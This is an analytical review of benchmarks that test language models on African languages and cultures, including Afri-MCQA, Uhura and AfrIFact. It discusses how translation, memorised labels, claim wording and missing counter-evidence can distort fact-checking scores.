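*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) found that language understanding is the main limitation when models answer questions about African cultures, which is nearly the opposite of what NaijaFacts concluded.

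The benchmark has about 7,500 question-answer pairs in 15 African languages from 12 countries. For each language, native speakers chose pictures from their own culture and wrote roughly 500 questions, both in that language and in English. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones. Local coordinators then reviewed the questions for accuracy and cultural fit.

Tonja and colleagues also ran two control tests from *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Odu and colleagues, 2025). AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and AfriMMLU consists of translated general-knowledge questions. Neither requires much knowledge of African cultures, so a lower score in an African language should mostly reflect the language. The table shows how many points lower each model scored on the controls in African languages than in English, followed by its accuracy on Afri-MCQA.

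| Model | Loss on AfriXNLI | Loss on AfriMMLU | Afri-MCQA, English | Afri-MCQA, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4 | 10.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 29.2 | 17.9 | 51.5 | 40.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 29.0 | 31.1 | 50.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 46.8 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 31.3 |

The models lost 2 to 20 points on the cultural questions and 11 to 47 on the controls. Tonja and colleagues treat the cultural losses as gaps in knowledge and the control losses as gaps in language understanding, and conclude that language matters more than knowledge.

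But all of these losses are differences between scores in English and scores in African languages. A fact that a model doesn't know in either language lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged, so none of these figures measures missing knowledge.

The errors in English are a better guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21% of the cultural questions wrong in English, and its accuracy was 2.4 points lower in African languages. The other models got 45% to 50% wrong in English, and their accuracy was 11 to 20 points lower in African languages. By this measure, language was the smaller problem for every model. Not all the English errors are due to missing knowledge, since a model can also misread a picture or reason badly about it.

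Guessing hides some of the language loss in the weaker models. With four options, a model that knows nothing should score 25%, so Qwen's 31% is close to the floor. The share of questions that a model can answer without guessing is roughly

(score − 25) / 75

This figure falls from 33% in English to 8% in African languages for Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B, but only from 72% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In NaijaFacts, the strongest models likewise lost little accuracy when British and American questions were asked in Nigerian languages, while weaker models lost most of theirs.

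Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two studies to their subjects. They argue that models have learned everyday culture well, so their errors there come mainly from language, but that they haven't learned official statistics in any language. The subject surely matters, but much of the disagreement could also come from how the studies define missing knowledge, since Afolabi and colleagues compare countries and Tonja and colleagues compare languages.

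Another result in *Afri-MCQA* counts against language as the main explanation. If language were the main factor, models should do worst on cultural questions in the languages where they do worst on the controls. Tonja and colleagues found that correlations between the two sets of scores were generally weak and not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that cultural and visual knowledge may also matter.

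Question format affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than language did. Its English score fell from 78% with answer options to 38% without them. When native speakers graded 50 of these open-ended answers in each of eight languages, Gemini did better in the African languages than in English. The sample is small, but it suggests that English isn't always the best language for asking about a local culture.

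Speech adds a difficulty that AfrIFact and NaijaFacts don't test. On spoken open-ended questions in African languages, the smaller models scored 2% to 5%, and the Qwen models could rarely identify the language.

### The same fact in different languages

Translated tests isolate the language effect more simply, because the facts stay the same. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) uses human translations of two English tests into six African languages. One contains multiple-choice science questions, and the other, TruthfulQA, tests whether models repeat false beliefs about subjects such as health, law and finance. All the models did better in English and were more likely to make false claims in the African languages.

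These results show that a model can give less truthful answers when the language changes, but they don't measure how accurately it answers questions about Africa. One Swahili answer option is about whether flying the American flag at night is disrespectful. A model could do well on such questions in Swahili and still get many facts about Kenya or Tanzania wrong.

Bayes and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-4 explained in English why dreams don't predict the future, whereas o1-preview's Amharic answer repeated a superstition that dreams can foretell success. Because the two answers come from different models, the example can't show that the language caused the error.

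Aggarwal and colleagues wrote about 800 questions on which country a city, artist, politician or festival comes from, translated them into 13 languages, including Swahili, and tested the same models in every language. Each model was more accurate when the question was in the language associated with the country. Llama-3-70B answered 2.4% of those questions wrong and 9.9% of the others. For Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, the error rates were 35% and 66%.

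Several models correctly answered in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but failed to do so in English or Swahili. A benchmark that measures a model's knowledge by its English scores would count this fact as missing, even though these models could retrieve it in Arabic.

In NaijaFacts, by contrast, scores on questions about Nigeria were lowest in Yoruba, probably because most of the answers come from a survey report written in English. For these statistics, the associated language may be English, even though the subject is Nigerian. A question about a Yoruba proverb might give the opposite result.

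### Checking claims without a document

AfrIFact's claims could also test knowledge if researchers removed the documents. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a task of this kind. A model receives only a claim, and a method must score from 0 to 1 how likely the claim is to be true. The paper compares 18 methods on nine datasets, using three small open models.

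The most direct method shows the model ten solved examples and then asks for its verdict. Other methods use the model's internal calculations instead of its written answer. INTRA, the team's own method, combines the model's vectors for the words of the claim into one vector at each of several middle layers. A simple classifier turns each layer's vector into a probability that the claim is true, and the final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

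Vazhentsev and colleagues report ROC-AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking 100. Asking directly scored 72.0 on average across the three models, and INTRA scored 73.3. Adding five search results to the direct question raised its score to 77.5. GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored 84.0 without search. Models can therefore check many claims from memory, at least in datasets that are mostly in English.

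The multilingual results are weaker. X-FACT, the only multilingual dataset, had enough claims to analyse five of its languages, none of them African. The best method for each language scored between 59 in Portuguese and 71 in Romanian. When asked directly about claims in languages other than English, models refused to answer or did something similar in up to 58% of cases. A test in Hausa or Twi would need to report refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the fact.

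AfrIFact's health claims would suit such a test because they are the same in all eleven languages. Researchers would have to leave out the NEI claims or check them separately, since that label doesn't record whether they are true. They could then compare four versions of each remaining claim.

| What the model sees | What it needs to answer correctly |
|---|---|
| The English claim alone | Knowledge of the fact |
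| The Hausa claim alone | Understanding of Hausa and knowledge of the fact |
| The Hausa claim and document | Understanding of Hausa, and either careful reading or knowledge of the fact |
| The Hausa claim and a document with the fact changed | Understanding of Hausa, careful reading and the ability to set memory aside |

In the last version, the correct label would also change. If a document were changed to say that cholera spreads through mosquito bites, the correct label for a claim that it does would be SUPPORTS.

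Suppose a model labelled 85% of the Hausa claims correctly with the document. If it also scored 80% on the claims alone, memory could account for most of its success. If it scored 50% on the claims alone, which is chance when choosing between true and false, the document must account for the improvement. Scores between these would be harder to interpret, partly because the wording of a claim can reveal its label.

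Poly-FEVER and Multi-Hall-SA include closed-book tests of claims in African languages, but neither set of published results compares performance on a claim alone with performance on the same claim and its source document. Azime and colleagues could make that comparison with their existing data by rerunning their prompts without the document and with adjusted instructions.

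## What can distort or date the scores?

A benchmark score can be too high because the wording of the claims reveals their labels, or too low because a translator wrote an awkward sentence. It can also become misleading if newer models have trained on the test. Azime and colleagues have ruled out few of these problems for AfrIFact, but researchers could check for most of them with little effort.

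### Guessing the label from the claim

If writers use certain words mainly in false claims, a model can learn to recognise those words instead of using the evidence. Researchers test for this by hiding the evidence. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on FEVER's claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of the claims correctly, where always giving the same answer would score 33.3%. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar 61.5% for a related model, which reached 88.9% when it also had the evidence. That model could therefore get about half of its advantage over guessing from the claim alone.

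Much of this came from negation, which FEVER's writers relied on to make false claims. In the training data, 83% of the uses of "did not" were in refuted claims, as were 90% of those of "yet to". World knowledge could also have helped a model recognise some false claims. To estimate how much, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model twice, once with word vectors that carry some world knowledge and once with random ones. It scored 57.3% with the first and 54.1% with the second, so world knowledge seems to have contributed little.

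To test whether models use the evidence, researchers paired FEVER claims. One FEVER item pairs the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" with a sentence that describes him as English. The researchers wrote a second item in which both the claim and the sentence call him American. Combining each claim with each sentence gives four items, and each claim appears once as SUPPORTS and once as REFUTES. A model that ignores the evidence gives a claim the same answer both times, so it gets at most half of the items right. Three models trained on FEVER scored 81% to 86% on its ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 56% to 59% on the new test.

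*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a much larger set of pairs built mostly from real edits to Wikipedia. One edit raised the sales figure for the Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports a claim that sales were below 5 million, and the new one refutes it. When researchers changed the evidence so that it no longer matched the original label, a model trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%.

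Newer models still miss some changes of this kind. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) altered the numbers in true claims to make them false, and GPT-5.4 Pro labelled 74.0% of the altered claims correctly. This figure understates the model's accuracy because about a fifth of the claims had their number replaced with "#" symbols and were counted as false, although "not enough information" would be a more natural label. GPT-5.4 Pro got 17% of these right and roughly 87% of the rest.

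Aarnes and Setty's experiments with a small model, Qwen3-8B, are more worrying for anyone who plans to fine-tune on a benchmark. After training on unaltered claims, the model correctly accepted 95.8% of the true ones but rejected only 8.7% of the altered versions. It had learned to confirm claims that looked familiar. Training on altered claims raised the rejection rate to 97.7%. But when they changed the number in the evidence instead of the claim, the model trained on altered claims judged both versions correctly in only 54% of pairs, compared with 84% for the model without fine-tuning. A paired test should therefore change the claim in some items and the evidence in others.

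Azime and colleagues report no claim-only score for AfrIFact, so it is unclear how well a model could judge its claims from their wording alone. The risk of inflated scores is greatest for models fine-tuned on AfrIFact, which can learn its writers' habits. A model that sees at most three solved examples has little chance to learn those habits, though it may already associate negation with false claims.

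*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests how well three kinds of program can label claims from their text alone: simple classifiers that weigh the words in a claim, fine-tuned transformers (the model family that includes BERT), and large language models that receive only a prompt. A simple classifier would suit AfrIFact, which has few claims per language. A researcher could train one on nine tenths of the Hausa claims, test it on the rest, and repeat this until every claim had been tested. A score well above the share of the most common label would show that some labels can be predicted from the wording. A language model's claim-only score would be harder to interpret, because it might also reflect facts the model learned in training.

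### Harder claims in some languages

AfrIFact's culture-and-news claims differ by language, and some sets seem much harder than others. The table shows zero-shot scores, with only the document supplied unless otherwise noted.

| | Twi | Shona | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in MADLAD (MB) | 25 | 266 | 2,400 |
| GPT-5.2, health | 79.2 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2, culture and news | 91.5 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
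| GPT-5.2, culture and news, with span | 78.0 | 85.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, culture and news | 51.0 | 66.3 | 64.8 |

GPT-5.2 scored 20 points higher in Twi than in Swahili on culture and news, although Swahili has nearly 100 times as much web text. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. On the health claims, which are the same in both languages, the model scored higher in Swahili. Across all ten African languages, its health scores and its culture-and-news scores have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.1. If both mainly reflected how well the model handles each language, they should rank the languages similarly.

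The lack of BBC articles in Twi doesn't explain the pattern, because Shona, Wolof and isiZulu lack them too, and GPT-5.2 scored between 69% and 74% in those languages.

Gemma 3 27B did worse in Twi than in Swahili, so the Twi claims aren't easy for every model. A model probably has to read a language fairly well before it can benefit from easy claims in it. If so, the culture-and-news scores combine language ability with the difficulty of the claims, and a developer couldn't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount for each language.

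Labels could also be part of the cause. The Shona annotators agreed almost perfectly, yet GPT-5.2's answers differed from their labels on a quarter of the claims. Weak Shona is an unlikely reason, because Shona was the model's second-best African language on health. The claims may be harder for the model than for people, or the annotators may have shared a rule that the model didn't follow. Marking the evidence raised the Shona score by 11 points, which suggests GPT-5.2 had trouble finding the right sentence in some documents. Marking made no difference in Swahili and lowered the Twi score by more than 13 points, so the evidence marked in Twi needs checking.

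Researchers could separate these causes by translating 200 Twi and 200 Swahili items, including their documents, into English and running GPT-5.2 on them. If the Swahili items still scored about 20 points lower, the cause would have to be the claims or their labels. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be how the model handles the two languages. Swahili speakers could also relabel the claims for which several strong models agree on a label that differs from the recorded one.

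### Translated claims

The health claims avoid the problem of unequal items, but people translated them from English. An accurate translation can still differ from what a speaker of the language would write. It might follow English word order, or use an official term for a disease that most people call by a local name. Such sentences might be harder than native ones for a model trained mainly on ordinary Hausa text, but easier for a model trained on translations. Developers often train on translations because these languages have so little original text.

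Artetxe and colleagues found evidence of this second effect in translated test sets. They machine-translated English training data into another language and back, so that it resembled the translated test sentences. Models trained on this data scored 2.8 points higher on those sentences.

AfrIFact's results show a similar pattern. The table compares AfriqueQwen-14B, whose training data included translated text, with Qwen 3 14B, the model it is based on. Both models received the document and three solved examples.

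| | Qwen 3 14B | AfriqueQwen-14B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African languages, health (translated) | 37.9 | 68.5 | 30.6 |
| African languages, culture and news (native) | 45.9 | 60.4 | 14.4 |
| English, health (original) | 61.0 | 79.4 | 18.4 |
| English, culture and news (original) | 54.4 | 86.9 | 32.5 |

In the African languages, AfriqueQwen-14B gained twice as much on the translated health claims as on the native culture-and-news claims. Health doesn't seem to be an easier subject to improve on, because in English the health score rose less than the culture-and-news score. An advantage on translated text would produce this pattern, but the scores don't prove it, since the English culture-and-news claims differ from the African ones and the two models may respond differently to the prompt.

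To measure the effect of translation directly, native speakers could write new health claims in Hausa from the Hausa documents, without seeing the English. If AfriqueQwen-14B scored much lower on these than on the translated claims, its published health results would overstate how well it checks claims that Hausa speakers write. Similar scores would mean that translation matters little. The SSA-COMET checks by Azime and colleagues don't settle this, because the metric doesn't separately measure how natural a translation sounds.

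### Documents and labels a model has already seen

AfrIFact's documents come from the WHO, Wikipedia and the BBC, so most large models have probably trained on many of them. A model trained on a WHO page about cholera may retain facts about how the disease spreads, but it still has to work out how each claim relates to the page. If it has trained on the benchmark's labels, it can repeat the recorded answer without working that out.

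Having seen the document in training doesn't always raise a model's score. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested commercial language models with texts whose facts the researchers had changed. The models generally followed the text when it contradicted what they had learned in training, but they tended to fill in memorized facts when the text lacked the relevant information. A model that does this might wrongly label a true NEI claim SUPPORTS. Memorized facts could raise scores on supported and refuted claims while lowering them on NEI claims, and an overall score would not show either effect.

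The published GPT-5.2 scores are unlikely to reflect memorised labels, because OpenAI released the model in December 2025, four months before AfrIFact appeared. Later models are more likely to have memorised them. The dataset's access conditions make accidental training on it less likely, but people could still copy the data elsewhere. The parallel health claims are especially vulnerable, because a model that had memorised the English labels might recognise the same claims in the other ten languages.

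A model that keeps its old answer after a fact in the document changes might have memorised the label, or it might be relying on background knowledge of the subject. To tell these apart, annotators could write new claims about the same documents after the model's training has ended. If the old and new claims are equally difficult, a model that has memorised labels should do better on the old ones, while a model that has memorised only the documents should do about equally well on both. Benchmark builders could prepare for this comparison by keeping some claims private from the start.

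Systems that search the open web can also find the answer in someone else's fact-check. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) examined MultiFC, an English dataset with evidence collected through Google. For 69.7% of its false claims, the evidence included a fact-checking article or text that discussed whether the claim was true. A BERT model trained on this evidence labelled about 59% of PolitiFact's claims correctly when such text was present and 26% when it wasn't. AfrIFact avoids the problem by supplying fixed documents. Anyone using its claims to test a system with web access would have to block copies of the dataset and, for real rumours, set a date limit like AVeriTeC's.

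### Facts that change

The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title" was true until July 2019, when the Romanian tennis player Simona Halep won one. A change like this doesn't affect AfrIFact's labels when they are used as intended, because they refer to a stored document. In a closed-book test, where the model doesn't see the document, it can make the labels wrong, as with Multi-Hall-SA's claim about the deadline for unemployment benefits.

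Builders of closed-book tests can put a date in each claim and review the labels regularly. For AfrIFact, it would be more useful to store the date of each document and add newer versions when the facts change, as VitaminC does with Wikipedia edits. Researchers could then test whether a model changes its verdict when the page about a minister or a football team changes. Finding enough edits would be harder than in English. VitaminC's annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences, mostly from popular English pages and pages linked to them, and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. The Twi and Wolof editions of Wikipedia have far fewer articles, so annotators might have to write some of the newer versions themselves.

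### Rumours that no document refutes

AfrIFact's annotators wrote their claims from documents, so each refuted claim must have a passage that contradicts it, but a real rumour may not have one. Glockner and colleagues discuss the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Nobody had published an article saying that it wouldn't. Fact-checkers traced the rumour to the idea that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil taken from sharks, and showed that this was wrong.

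To see how common this is, the team analysed 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, two American fact-checking organisations. They set aside 25 that involved images, scam websites or similar material, and recorded the main way the fact-checkers had refuted each of the other 75.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the reasoning or source behind it didn't support it | 35 |
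| Found evidence that directly contradicted it | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trusted evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on experts | 1 |

Only 20 of the 75 claims (about 27%) resemble AfrIFact's REFUTES claims. For most of the others, a model that followed AfrIFact's rules perfectly would answer NEI. For example, given a page about squalene and the claim about sharks, the correct label under those rules would be NEI, while a fact-checker would call the claim false.

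Even a claim that sounds easy to check can lack a written refutation. One of the 75 claims was that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco were illiterate. No comparable official figures existed, and the fact-checkers rejected the claim because it relied on a ten-year-old document from the American aid agency USAID.

Glockner and colleagues caution that PolitiFact and Snopes mostly check claims from English-speaking countries where trusted government documents are plentiful. Someone searching only in Wolof or Twi would probably find direct written counter-evidence for an even smaller share of rumours, though nobody seems to have measured this.

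Interviews with 19 fact-checkers in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa support that expectation (Uzuegbunam, Ononiwu and Magack, republished by allAfrica, 2026). In Cameroon, officials rarely cooperate and eyewitnesses are often too frightened to talk. In Kenya, many politicians and officials ignore requests to respond to viral claims. Evidence that would settle a claim may therefore never reach a public document. Cameroonian fact-checkers also mostly avoid political claims out of fear, so a benchmark built from their published work would contain mainly claims about accidents, robberies and celebrities.

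Misinformation also spreads in formats that AfrIFact doesn't cover. The researchers mention old videos of violence that people share as breaking news without the date or place, and false claims that spread in closed WhatsApp groups. A text-only model can't tell when a video was filmed. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that Dubawa, a West African fact-checking project, is working with TikTok against misinformation and AI-generated content before Nigeria's 2027 elections.

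Scores on claims collected from fact-checkers can also be distorted when models decline to classify some of them. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) collected 61,514 such claims in 30 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73.3%, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims. If the accuracy figures cover only the claims each model classified, GPT-4o was correct on about 42% of all the claims, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which declined only 10%, was correct on about 56%. Both models are now old, but AfrIFact can't show whether newer open models decline less often, because it mostly tests them by comparing the probabilities of three fixed labels, which gives them no way to decline.

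AfrIFact's controlled claims are useful because they isolate one skill. When a system fails on a rumour, it may have searched badly, misread a page or had nothing to find. Supplying the right document rules out bad searches and missing evidence. Aarnes and Setty gave their models the correct evidence for the same reason, and Glockner and colleagues write that the limits they found don't devalue existing datasets. A low score is good evidence that a model will struggle with rumours, because a model that can't tell that a Wolof sentence contradicts a claim will also struggle with Wolof rumours, even when a refutation exists. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model can handle them, because most of the false claims that Glockner and colleagues studied required fact-checkers to find out where the claim came from, which AfrIFact doesn't test.

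A smaller set of real rumours could test that missing skill. One Kenyan organisation lets people send in viral photos and memes for checking. With the senders' consent, benchmark builders could collect text rumours in the same way, keeping each one's original wording, date and source. Fact-checkers would record the verdict and how they reached it. These claims would need a label for "false, but not directly contradicted by any document", since none of AfrIFact's three labels covers that case.

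More fact-checkers may soon be able to do this work in African languages. Adelagun (2026), in *2027*, reports on a workshop that trained journalists from Nigerian states including Lagos, Enugu, Edo and Oyo in indigenous-language reporting. If they publish fact-checks in Yoruba or Igbo, search systems would also have written refutations to find, at least for recurring rumours.
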